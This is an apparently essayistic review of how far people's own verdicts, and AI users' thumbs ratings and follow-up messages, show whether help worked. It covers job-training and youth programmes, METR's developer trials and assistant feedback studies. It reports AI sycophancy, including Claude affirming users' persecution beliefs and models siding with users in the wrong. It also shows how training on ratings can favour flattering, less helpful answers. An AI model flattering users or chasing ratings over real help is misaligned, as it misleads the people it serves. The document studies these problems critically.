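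A later version of the paper, Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2020), *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, reported the same main results. Their 2021 book, *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, extended the work to two more programmes. One again showed essentially no relationship between opinions and effects. The other, in Connecticut, showed a modest relationship, mainly among older participants. Smith and colleagues suspect that the Connecticut survey question was better worded. They advise readers to put little trust in the questions that evaluators now use, but they think better ones might work.

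David McKenzie, an economist at the World Bank, evaluated a business plan competition in Nigeria whose winners received an average of about $50,000 each. Three years after they applied, he asked winners how their businesses would be doing if they had lost, and losers how theirs would be doing if they had won. He checked each group's answers against the other group's actual results.

Suppose the winners of a prize now have eight employees on average and the losers have five. If the winners guess that they would have had only three without the prize, they credit it with five jobs when it created three. McKenzie found this kind of mistake, as he explains in the World Bank's *What's New in Measuring Subjective Expectations?* Winners thought they would be doing worse without the prize than the losers actually were, and losers thought they would be doing much better with it than the winners actually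 were.

Both the winners and the losers apparently believed that the money mattered more than it did. Gratitude might explain the winners' mistake but not the losers', since they had nothing to be grateful for. *Can business owners form accurate counterfactuals?* (McKenzie, 2016) reports that the answers didn't even rank groups of owners correctly by how much they gained, so an evaluator couldn't correct for the mistake by lowering everyone's estimate.

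Losers did estimate reasonably well how much winning would have raised their chance of running a business at all. McKenzie warns that this may not show much insight, because the prize raised that chance by nearly as much as it could have. However, a trial of grants and training for young women in Kenya, by Pamela Jakiela and her coauthors, found that participants had remarkably accurate beliefs about how the programmes affected the kind of work people did. It may be easier to judge whether help changes someone's occupation than how much it changes their sales, because people can see what their neighbours do for a living but not what they earn. This is speculation from two trials, but worth testing.

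The most reliable remedy is a comparison group, but a provider that can't have one can still ask better questions. If it asks the tenant "Did the letter help?", she has to choose her own baseline, and she may well compare today with the frightening day the landlord wrote. She is more likely to think about the alternative if the provider asks "What would you have done without the assistant?" She can probably say whether she would have phoned an advice line, even if she can't say what would have happened next.

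### Lowered expectations

The economist Amartya Sen raised a deeper worry, that people who have been poor or powerless for a long time may adjust their hopes to what seems possible and then report that they are content. Philosophers call these adjusted hopes adapted preferences. The plantation workers who said they were "satisfied" because they had no other job are a mild example, though they could still explain what was wrong when asked.

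One of Sen's examples is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers (48.5%) said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of the widows. Widows were among the most deprived people in Indian society, so Sen doubted that they were so much healthier. He thought it more likely that they had learned to expect very little. Sen also pointed out that people in Kerala lived longer than people elsewhere in India but reported more illness, while people in Bihar lived much shorter lives but reported less. Better schooling and more contact with doctors may teach people to recognise illnesses they would otherwise put up with.

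If Sen is right, recipients' verdicts can rank services in the wrong order. A clinic that treats its patients well may teach them to expect more, and so get worse scores than a neglectful clinic. The same could happen to an assistant. A tenant whom housing offices have ignored for years may be delighted with any prompt and courteous reply, while a lawyer may complain about the same reply.

The obvious objection to discounting recipients' own judgments is that it gives providers an excuse to overrule them, for example by telling a widow who says she is content that she isn't. The economist Robert Sugden objected that Sen's emphasis on what people have *reason* to value, rather than what they actually want, could let others restrict their choices. Aid agencies would be especially tempted. An agency whose food parcels are resold could decide that the families selling them have adapted to hunger,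 when in fact they need medicine. An AI company could dismiss complaints about a preachy assistant by claiming that users have got used to flattery.

Sen proposed looking at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can read, avoid preventable illness or appear in public without shame, and leaving it to public discussion to choose and weight these things. This answers part of the objection, because an evaluator can measure a widow's weight and treat her anaemia without claiming to know better than she does what makes a good life. But a majority can be as overbearing as an expert, and public discussion tends to leave out the people who have learned to expect little.

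Evaluators also need to know whether a recipient has adjusted her standard or simply cares about different things. They can find out by telling her what else is available and asking again. If the tenant is happy with a vague letter, the evaluator can show her a better one. If she then prefers the better letter, her first verdict reflected low expectations. If she still prefers the vague one because she wants to stay on good terms with her uncle, the evaluator has learned what she values and has no grounds to correct her. Both outcomes rest on the recipient's own judgment. This method works for letters, which take almost no effort to produce, but showing someone an alternative that she can't have may be cruel.

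### Harm that feels like help

So far, recipients have mostly overrated help that did some good or none. An American trial suggests that they can also feel grateful for help that harmed them.

In the 1930s Richard Clarke Cabot, a Harvard physician, set up the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study to keep boys in two Massachusetts towns out of trouble. *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) describes how psychologists matched similar boys in pairs and tossed a coin to decide which one would get help. Half the boys were difficult and half were average. Counsellors visited those in the programme about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They tutored them, took them on trips, encouraged them to go to summer camps and advised their families. The other boys got no special help. Wartime shortages cut the study from 325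 pairs to 253.

Researchers found no effect on crime in 1948 or 1956. Joan McCord, a criminologist, traced the men again in the late 1970s, about 30 years after the programme ended, when they were on average 47. According to NZ Skeptics' *Is Counselling Useful?* (1995), about two thirds of the treated men said the project had been helpful and had improved their lives, and most had fond memories of their counsellors. But the treated men had done worse than the others. They were more likely to have committed at least two crimes, to show signs of alcoholism or mental illness, to have heart trouble or high blood pressure, and to have died before 35. They also tended to have less prestigious jobs.

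McCord combined the most serious outcomes into one measure, covering conviction for a serious crime, early death, and a diagnosis of alcoholism or severe mental illness. At least one of these applied to 42% of the treated group and 32% of the comparison group. If the programme had done nothing, a gap that large between groups of this size would appear about one time in fifty. Northeastern University's *This researcher faced pushback* reports that McCord got hostile phone calls over the finding and that people yelled at her in public.

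The result is open to some doubt. McCord looked at many outcomes, and some of the differences were small, as NZ Skeptics stress. Her finding about early death rested on very few cases, and when Welsh and colleagues followed the men up again 72 years after the programme, they found no statistically significant difference in mortality. The median age at death was 69 in the treated group and 70 in the other. They couldn't rule out a modest effect on lifespan, and they didn't re-examine crime or alcoholism. The programme probably harmed some of the boys and very likely didn't achieve its aims.

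Some of the grateful men may have been right. If the estimate is right, a gap of ten percentage points means that the programme caused a bad outcome for at least one man in ten. The other nine may have escaped harm, and some of them surely benefited from the tutoring or enjoyed summers they would not otherwise have had. But the men's opinions are poor evidence about the programme as a whole, because a man who drank too much at 45 could not know whether he would have done so without it. He could remember his counsellor's kindness, and might naturally assume that someone so kind had done him good.

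McCord later suggested that the boys may have encouraged each other's bad behaviour at summer camp. If so, they were harmed by something they probably enjoyed. McCord's *Cures That Harm* (2003) described five types of crime prevention programme that were well designed and well run but had harmed some participants.

To detect this kind of harm, an evaluator needs a comparison group, several outcomes and a long follow-up. The follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 had comparison groups but missed the harm. Few AI companies could wait 30 years, and by then the assistant they were studying would no longer be in use. But a pleasant, attentive assistant that flatters its users could earn the same gratitude as Cabot's counsellors while doing harm that no user connects with it.

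### Programmers and their AI tools

Programmers are a good group for testing whether AI users can judge how much AI helps them. They know their work well, they can see whether the code runs, and researchers can time them.

*Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a trial run in early 2025 by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The trial involved 16 experienced developers who were working on their own open-source projects. They listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, most of them an hour or two long. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI.

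Dubach (2026) notes that the developers took 19% longer to complete the tasks with AI but believed that it had made them 20% faster. The trial was small, and the confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. But even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% speedup they perceived.

The developers had no obvious reason to be polite to software. Unlike the job trainees and the tenant, they had done some tasks with AI and some without, within a few months, but they still misjudged its effect. Programming tasks vary so much in length that it's hard to notice when one kind takes a fifth longer on average. The developers may also have judged by effort, because waiting for an AI tool and checking its work can feel easier than writing code, even when it takes longer. Making work easier is a real benefit, but the developers had reported saving time.

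The trial is now out of date as evidence on whether AI speeds up programmers. METR (2026) describes a follow-up that began in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that carry out whole tasks. The follow-up covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time taken with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
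| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR regards these later figures as unreliable, mostly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. More of them refused to take part, since they would have had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would halve the time for three of them and make no difference to the rest. Over all ten, it would save 15% of her time. If she keeps those three out of the trial, the researchers will measure no saving. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put some people off as well, and developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken.

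METR concluded that AI had probably begun to speed developers up by early 2026, and that its figures likely understated the speedup. Programmers who praise AI today may therefore be right that it helps them. But the first trial showed that skilled people can be confidently wrong about even the direction of an effect on their own work, so their enthusiasm can't establish its size. A developer's refusal to work without AI is stronger evidence than praise because it costs her money, but she may refuse only because AI makes the work more pleasant.

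METR has since asked about value as well as speed. It surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and their median answers were that AI had made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. These answers are consistent, because people with faster tools may take on tasks that were not worth doing before. But the workers were still guessing how they would have done without AI, and many of them no longer work without it.

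RealHumanEval (Mozannar et al., 2024) examined whether programmers can tell which model helps them more. More than 200 programmers solved coding problems, most of them with suggestions or chat replies from one of several language models. Better models tended to make programmers more productive, though by less than their benchmark scores would suggest. But programmers' preferences, such as how readily they accepted a model's suggestions, did not correlate with how well they performed. The models are now obsolete and the researchers set the problems, so the result is mainly of historical interest. It still raises doubt about counting accepted suggestions as a measure of help, because a programmer who accepts a suggestion in a second may then spend an hour finding the bug in it.

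### Which questions recipients can answer

These errors affect some questions more than others. The tenant can say whether she sent the letter and whether it arrived in time, but to say that it saved her home, she also has to judge what caused the outcome.

| Question for the tenant | What she has to go on | What could mislead her or the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Did you send the letter? | Her own memory | Forgetting, or embarrassment at not having sent it |
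| Could you get help when you needed it? | Her own experience | Low expectations of what help should be like |
| Did the assistant treat you with respect? | Her own experience | Courtesy, fear and low expectations |
| What would you have done without it? | Her plans at the time | Hindsight |
| Did the letter save your home? | A guess about the landlord | Recovery that would have happened anyway |
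| How much better off are you because of it? | A guess about a life she didn't live | All of these |

Several trials show that people misjudge the size and cause of effects (the bottom of this table), but the idea that they report respect and access accurately (the top) rests mostly on common sense. Only the recipient can say whether she was treated with respect, but she may not speak freely, especially if the provider's own staff are asking.

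Recipients can be wrong even about which services they received. In the job training trial, Smith and colleagues compared what trainees said they had received with the programme's own records. The two mostly matched for classroom training in a trade, but often differed for subsidised training on the job and help with looking for work. The records may have been wrong, or trainees placed with an employer may have thought of the placement as an ordinary job. This is easier for an AI company, which keeps the conversation and needs to ask the tenant only about what happened afterwards.

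A tenant can't know how things would have turned out without help, but her answer about what she would have done instead is useful for choosing a comparison group. If most tenants say they would have ignored the landlord's letter, the company should compare them with people who got no help. If most say they would have phoned a free advice line, it should compare them with people who phoned one.

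## What AI users report at the moment of use

After the tenant reads her draft letter, she can press a thumbs-up button, type "thanks", ask for a gentler version, or copy the text and leave. AI companies can record all of this for far more people than any aid agency could interview. But these responses come before she has sent the letter or heard back from her landlord.

### Buttons, surveys and votes

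Many assistants show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons with each answer. Anthropic says that pressing either one on Claude.ai also anonymously shares the full text of the conversation with the company.

People rarely rate an AI's replies in the middle of a job. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google built for its own programmers. The 372 users in the sample rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and only 2% of conversations contained a rating. Visitors to the public website of Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 rated about 7% of its replies, according to *BlenderBot 3* (2022). Those visitors had probably come to try out the chatbot rather than to get work done.

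Most users may press a feedback button at some point. *Constraining Participation* (2024) reports a survey of 526 chatbot users in which about 400 had done so. Of 152 who had also written a comment, only 17 rated the follow-up they got, so it seems that few received the reply that Keystone calls "closing the loop".

Companies can also show users a one-question survey on the screen. This has an advantage over the buttons because the company can pick users at random and count how many decline. However, those who decline may still differ from those who answer.

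On public voting sites such as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking, much as developers turn raters' choices into scores. Voters know what they meant by the prompt, while a rater has to guess. They also see a second answer to compare with the first, which the tenant normally doesn't.

However, users who rate an answer may not need it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, compared conversations from Chatbot Arena with WildChat, a collection from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their chats. The Arena conversations were shorter and contained more edge cases and ill-defined tasks, because people went there to evaluate models. The WildChat conversations were closer to real needs. Someone who asks for a letter to a landlord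 just to see which model writes it better is a rater who makes up her own prompts. She risks nothing by preferring the bolder letter, because she won't send it.

### Reading verdicts off the conversation

Since so few users click thumbs up or down, researchers also look at what they type next. Users may thank the assistant, correct it, rephrase the request or ask for something it left out. Nam and colleagues had a language model grade the mood of each follow-up message. About 7% of all turns were negative and 1% were positive, together 13 times as many as had a thumbs rating. When two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, the model's labels matched theirs 75% of the time.

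The amount of feedback researchers find depends heavily on what they count as feedback. *WildFeedback* (2024) had GPT-4 search WildChat for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction and found them in 12.8% of conversations with more than one exchange. Liu and colleagues labelled some WildChat conversations by hand and counted any request that implied a shortcoming, such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" By that standard, 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth turn onwards contained feedback, mostly negative. If the tenant asks for a gentler tone, she may be disappointed with the draft or just working on it with the assistant.

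A large study of ChatGPT conversations also inferred satisfaction from follow-up messages, and found that good interactions outnumbered bad ones by more than four to one in mid-2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* notes that people who labelled the quality of interactions to check the method hardly agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.13). Thumbs ratings on Claude were similarly favourable, with about 80% positive in a sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, *Who's in Charge?*, 2026).

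| Source | Kind of verdict | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues | Mood of the next message | About 7 negative to 1 positive |
| *WildFeedback* | Signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction | About 2.5 negative to 1 positive |
| *BlenderBot 3* | Thumbs | Slightly more positive than negative |
| Sharma and colleagues | Thumbs | About 4 positive to 1 negative |
| eDiscovery Today | Satisfaction inferred from follow-ups | More than 4 positive to 1 negative |

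These figures, one in eight for Google's programmers and four in five for ChatGPT's users, can't be taken as how often each group got help. Programmers who are debugging have more to complain about than people chatting, and people have less reason to write a message when an answer works. The level of a figure by itself means very little, but a company can compare its own figure from month to month if its users and method stay the same.

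Other signals are ambiguous too. About a third of the conversations in the Google study contained only one message from the user, so there was no follow-up to grade. A programmer who got the right answer immediately and one who gave up would both leave such a record. Conversation length is also hard to interpret. In the Google study, conversations with a negative mood were the longest, at about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones. But *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020) reports that among people talking to experimental chatbots on Amazon's Echo speakers in 2017, longer conversations tended to contain more praise. A long conversation about a bug often means that the fix isn't working, whereas people chatting for fun keep going because they enjoy it. The Echo users' ratings didn't correlate with the feedback they voiced during the same conversations.

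### How unequal response can reverse a ranking

Suppose a company gives each of two models to 10,000 users. Model A helps 80% of its users and Model B helps 75%. All users know whether they were helped, and all ratings are honest. With either model, 3% of the users who weren't helped press thumbs-down. But among the users who were helped, 2% press thumbs-up for Model B, compared with 1% for Model A.

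| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Users helped | 8,000 | 7,500 |
| Users not helped | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Thumbs up | 80 | 150 |
| Thumbs down | 60 | 75 |
| Share of ratings that are positive | 57% | 67% |

The worse model wins by ten points. Model B might get more thumbs-ups simply because it ends its answers warmly, or because the button is easier to notice. The general rule is

thumbs up ÷ thumbs down = (helped ÷ not helped) × (response rate of the helped ÷ response rate of the rest).

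This gives 4 × 1/3, or about 1.3, for Model A and 3 × 2/3, or 2, for Model B. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because the company would get the same wrong ranking with a smaller margin of error.

A company can't tell from its ratings how many satisfied users left none. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) assumes that dissatisfied users are more likely to respond. If they are three times as likely to respond as satisfied users, a figure of 80% positive ratings, like Claude's, would mean that about 92% of users were satisfied. If satisfied users are twice as likely to respond instead, about 67% were satisfied. The share of positive ratings on Claude rose from 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025. The models probably improved, but Sharma and colleagues warn that the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed too.

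*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* proposes weighting each topic's ratings by the topic's share of conversations. Suppose 90% of conversations are about coding, where 90% of ratings are positive, and 10% are about relationships, where 50% are. If half of all ratings come from the relationship conversations, the raw average is 70%, and the weighted average is 86%. The correction works if satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to respond within each topic. In the example of Models A and B they aren't, so Model B would probably stay ahead.

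*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) has a language model guess how users would rate each conversation, including conversations that nobody rated. In a simplified version, suppose the guess is "satisfied" for 90% of the conversations that got a thumbs-up and 30% of those that got a thumbs-down. Over all of Model A's conversations, it is "satisfied" 78% of the time. If *h* is the true share of satisfied users, then

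0.9*h* + 0.3(1 − *h*) = 0.78,

so *h* is 80%. The same sum for Model B gives 75%, which puts the models in the right order.

The method works only if the guesses are equally accurate for people who leave ratings and people who don't. Furious users would violate this condition because they are both easy to recognise and likely to press thumbs-down. The researchers tested the method on customer service conversations that annotators had rated, using language models to play customers deciding whether to leave a rating. It is still unknown how well the method works when real customers don't leave ratings.

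### What users approve of

Even if every user responded, their verdicts could favour the wrong answers. Liu and colleagues found that people in Chatbot Arena often praised a model to encourage it to do something harmful it was supposed to refuse. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) used various signals to choose a chatbot's replies. Choosing replies that users were likely to answer produced the most controversial messages, perhaps because people respond when provoked.

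In a study published in January 2026, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of Toronto examined how a conversation with Claude might lead users to believe something false, adopt moral judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. In the worst cases, Claude assured people that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them, or declared a user's partner abusive. It also wrote complete romantic messages for users, with instructions on when to send them.

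The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly valued or did afterwards, so they mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning whether a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. Claude Opus 4.5 graded 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. The potential was severe for beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for moral judgements in about 1 in 2,100, and for actions in about 1 in 6,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

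The researchers then graded the level of risk in the conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk to the user's beliefs, values or actions got a larger share of thumbs-ups than the overall 80%, and this was true for each of the three types of risk. The pattern also held across subject areas, so kinder ratings for conversations about relationships don't fully explain it.

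Some transcripts also contained signs that the harm had happened. Ratings were still above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they seemed to have acted against their values or taken on judgements that weren't theirs. According to Anthropic's summary, users like such conversations in the moment but tend to rate them poorly once they appear to have acted on the answers.

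That summary is slightly oversimplified, because the researchers compared different conversations rather than asking the same people twice. They also instructed the grader to count an action as being against a user's values only if the user expressed regret and connected it to the AI. People who have just written that they regret following Claude's advice will tend to press thumbs-down. Someone who sent a message on Claude's advice, lost a friend and never came back would not appear in this group. The finding about values probably rests on few cases, since the grader found no such actions among the 1.5 million conversations from December.

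The result for false beliefs is more informative, because a mistaken user sees no reason to complain. If Claude has falsely convinced a man that his colleagues are spying on him, he thinks it has told him something important. He can be grateful for something that harmed him, like the men who remembered their Cambridge-Somerville counsellors fondly.

The researchers saw only one conversation at a time, so they could rarely tell whether a user followed the advice, and they think they probably undercounted actual harm. They report that over 95% of the grader's labels were within one level of a human's. That standard is easy to meet with only four levels, because a grader that labeled everything "mild" would miss it only on the severe cases.

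What counts as a risk is also debatable. In an invented conversation that Sharma and colleagues used in a related test, someone with a deadline who hasn't eaten by early afternoon asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply firmly tells the user to stop and eat, then work for 45 minutes. Another gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. The grader counted the first reply as disempowering, but many tired, hungry people would prefer it and come to no harm, so high ratings for such answers wouldn't show that users had misjudged anything.

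Finally, the study couldn't show how the same users would have rated a different answer. People who want agreement may be more likely both to get agreeable answers and to press thumbs-up. To find out whether agreeable answers themselves lead to more thumbs-up, researchers have to assign answers to users at random.

### An experiment with flattering advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, did this for advice about personal conflicts. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had agreed that the poster was in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

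The flattery was often subtle. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) describes a user who had pretended to their girlfriend that they were unemployed for two years. The model replied that this was unconventional but seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict that Reddit readers had judged to be their fault. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour, then rated how right they were and how willing they were to make amends. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a flattering or a critical model for eight rounds.

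| Flattering compared with critical replies | Imagined conflict, reply warm or neutral in tone | Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Rating of the reply's quality, on a 7-point scale | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

Participants also trusted the flattering model more and, in the live chat, were 13% more inclined to use it again. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones. A company that chose between the two models by their ratings would have kept the one that made people less willing to apologise.

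Participants didn't seem to notice the flattery. According to HealthDay, they judged the two kinds of model equally objective. People who thought a reply came from an AI rated it lower than people who thought a human had written the same words, but it swayed them just as much.

These experiments are better evidence than the Claude ratings because they assigned flattery at random. But they included no neutral reply, so it is hard to tell how much flattery raised people's opinion of themselves and how much criticism lowered it. They also had no group that received no advice, which is needed to estimate benefit. In the live chats, nobody heard the other side of the story, so some participants may have been right to feel justified. The researchers measured what people intended and wrote during the study, not whether anyone later made up with a friend.

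The preference for flattery was also modest. In the live chats, flattery raised ratings by about half a point out of seven, and the critical model still scored about five, so people don't hate honest advice. But companies often choose between models that are much closer in quality than that, so half a point for flattery could easily determine which one they pick.

### What users can check on the spot

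An immediate thumbs rating costs the company almost nothing and comes with the conversation attached, so an engineer can see what went wrong. A company that waits to see whether users come back learns much later that they were unhappy, and doesn't learn why. Users' early mood is also only a weak predictor of whether they come back. Programmers at Google whose messages were more negative were less likely to use the assistant in the following month, but the correlation was only 0.15.

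In many tasks, the user can see the result immediately. One of Google's programmers thanked the assistant because its suggestion had fixed a build error. Another wrote "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!" Both had apparently tried the suggestion, so they were judging the result as well as the answer. Someone who asks where to find a phone setting or how to make a spreadsheet add up a column can also try the answer right away. Asking these users a month later would add little, and they might have forgotten.

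But the check has to test what the user is being asked about. METR's programmers could see whether their code ran, but not whether AI had saved them time. Code that builds today can also contain a bug that appears next week. Nam and colleagues note that users may be happy with an answer that is subtly wrong, or annoyed by a correct one they don't understand.

Complaints are probably more trustworthy than praise. When crowdworkers reviewed the ratings that visitors had given BlenderBot 3, they agreed with 79% of the dislikes and 70% of the likes. The visitors' most common complaints were that a reply was off topic or made no sense, both easy to notice.

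A complaint can be useful even if it isn't typical. If ten tenants report that the assistant quoted a law that no longer exists, the company should look into it, whatever other users think. Unequal response rates are most harmful when a company uses ratings to rank models or to estimate how many people it helped.

Users' praise is most informative when they can check the answer, so it is a little worrying that self-expression had the best ratio of good to bad interactions in the ChatGPT study, at seven to one, while technical help had one of the worst, at about two to one. The assistant may be better at conversation than at fixing things. But a user whose printer still doesn't work knows the advice failed, while a user who had a pleasant talk about a quarrel with her sister has no such test of whether the conversation helped.

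## Training assistants on users' own verdicts

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and follow-up messages can also serve as training data. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that this feedback costs an AI company nothing, that satisfied users are good for business, and that the company could use the feedback to adapt an assistant to each person. Unlike a rater's scores, the feedback also comes from the people who needed the help.

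The case for training on users' verdicts has three premises:

1. Users know whether an answer helped them.
2. A company can collect their verdicts.
3. A model trained to earn good verdicts will help users more.

The first two hold only roughly, since users can't check every answer on the spot and few of them use the feedback buttons. *Feedback by Design* (2026) notes that users rarely give detailed, well-formed feedback, and that most of what developers can use comes from short retries and terse follow-ups. Still, a company with millions of conversations could reasonably decide that users' verdicts are accurate and plentiful enough. Even then, training on them might not make the assistant more helpful.

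### How better ratings can mean worse help

Suppose an assistant can answer tenants who are behind on rent in two ways. In the candid answer, it tells the tenant that the landlord is partly right and proposes a payment plan. In the confident answer, it tells the tenant that they have a strong case and disputes the whole sum. Every tenant rates the answer.

| | Candid answer | Confident answer |
|---|---|---|
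| Share of tenants it helps | 80% | 60% |
| Thumbs-up from tenants it helps | 80% | 95% |
| Thumbs-up from tenants it doesn't help | 20% | 60% |
| Thumbs-up overall | 68% | 81% |
| Share of ratings that are correct | 80% | 73% |

At first the assistant gives the confident answer to only one tenant in ten. If the company followed up with its users, it would find that 79% of their ratings were correct, and might well decide they were good enough to train on.

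Developers usually train a model to earn more reward while penalising it for straying too far from its original behaviour. In the standard version, training multiplies the odds of the confident answer by exp(gap / β), where the gap is the difference in reward (here 0.81 − 0.68 = 0.13) and β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.05, the odds increase by a factor of about 13.5, from 1:9 to about 3:2. With β at 0.02, almost every tenant gets the confident answer.

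| | Tenants who get the confident answer | Thumbs-up | Tenants helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 69% | 78% |
| Gentle training (β = 0.05) | 60% | 76% | 68% |
| Strong training (β = 0.02) | 99% | 81% | 60% |

Ratings rise by 12 points and help falls by 18. Training has replaced answers that the tenants judge fairly well with answers that they judge badly, though the tenants are no more gullible than before. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people make it a target. Ratings can be accurate for most of an assistant's current answers and still be wrong about the ones that would earn the most thumbs-up.

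Training on ratings works when the highest-rated answers are also the most helpful. If the alternative to the candid answer left out the landlord's deadline, tenants would notice and rate it lower, and training would eliminate such answers.

### Turning complaints into training data

Researchers have also tried to train models on users' follow-up messages. *WildFeedback*, from 2024, did this in four steps:

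1. GPT-4 searches conversations for signs of dissatisfaction, using a list of nine, such as a request for a revision or a complaint about missing detail.
2. The answer that prompted the complaint becomes the worse half of a pair.
3. GPT-4 summarises what the user seems to have wanted, for example "concise and direct answers".
4. A model writes a new answer that follows the summary, and this becomes the better half.

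This produced 20,281 pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers first trained small models to imitate the better answers, then to prefer them to the worse ones. One model, Phi 3, raised its win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 24.3% to 34.9%. But most of that gain probably came from imitating GPT-4. Phi 3 reached 32.5% when the researchers trained it on pairs that GPT-4 had written and ranked without any user feedback. Another model, Qwen 2, did slightly better without the feedback than with it.

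Users never saw the "better" answers either. If the tenant writes "gentler, please", GPT-4 writes a gentler letter and the preference pair lists it as her preferred answer, although she might have found it too weak.

The tenant wanted a gentle letter because the landlord is her uncle, but if her first message didn't mention him, the pair also teaches the model to write gently to other tenants' landlords. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tried to remove such complaints by having a model pick out feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. Only 48% of the complaints in their sample qualified. In their example of one that didn't, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan.

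A newer method doesn't need the rewritten answer. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show the model the user's next message and check how that changes the probability of each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word) in its original answer. The training signal for each word is

log(probability after seeing the user's reply ÷ probability before).

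Suppose the model gave the word "demand" in the tenant's letter a probability of 20%. With "gentler, please" added to its context, it gives the same word 5%. The signal is ln(0.05 / 0.20), or about −1.4, so training makes "demand" less likely. Words unrelated to the complaint get roughly the same probability both times, so training barely affects them.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, improved on every benchmark they tried, though mostly by one to three points. A smaller one rose from 37.9% to 46.1% on AlpacaEval 2 but got slightly worse at hard maths and coding questions. The researchers also prove that, under idealised assumptions, the method makes answers more satisfying to the user who replied. That is a reason to expect fewer complaints, but an answer can satisfy a user without helping them.

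### Whether complaints teach a model anything

In a study presented at a language-processing conference in November 2025, Liu and colleagues concluded that such feedback reveals a good deal about users but is noisy training data. They took answers that users had complained about and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write two replacements, one using the complaint and one based on the original request alone. A reward model that was given the original request but not the complaint rated the version that used the complaint higher just 19% of the time. When the reward model was also given the complaint, this rose to 48%, no better than chance.

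They then trained two small models on each kind of replacement, using conversations from two sources, giving four comparisons. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly simple questions, using the complaints improved the scores in three of the four. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, using them lowered the scores in all four, in one case from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess what users left unsaid may make a model worse at following instructions that are already clear.

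Don-Yehiya and colleagues dispute this. They argue that complaints do help, but that the model judges fail to detect the improvement. To show this, they needed answers with known mistakes, so they had a model insert some. In one example, the correct answer gives a database command that deletes inactive accounts, and the damaged version omits the condition, so the command deletes every account. They made 2,000 damaged answers and asked two models to improve them, with and without a simulated complaint that explained the fix. They did the same with 1,000 answers that real users had complained about.

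| Share of problems fixed | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Planted mistakes, larger model | 86% | 96% |
| Planted mistakes, smaller model | 43% | 78% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

In a smaller test with planted mistakes, telling the models only that something was wrong also helped a little, which suggests that even a bare thumbs-down carries some information.

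Next they looked at cases in which only the version that used the complaint had fixed the problem. A strong model judge should have preferred that version every time. For the larger model's answers, it did so in 55% of cases with planted mistakes and 34% of those with real complaints. It seemed to prefer improvements in style, and it did worst on problems that a similar model couldn't fix without help. *WildFeedback* had also found that GPT-4 often failed to favour the answers that followed users' wishes until it got a checklist of them.

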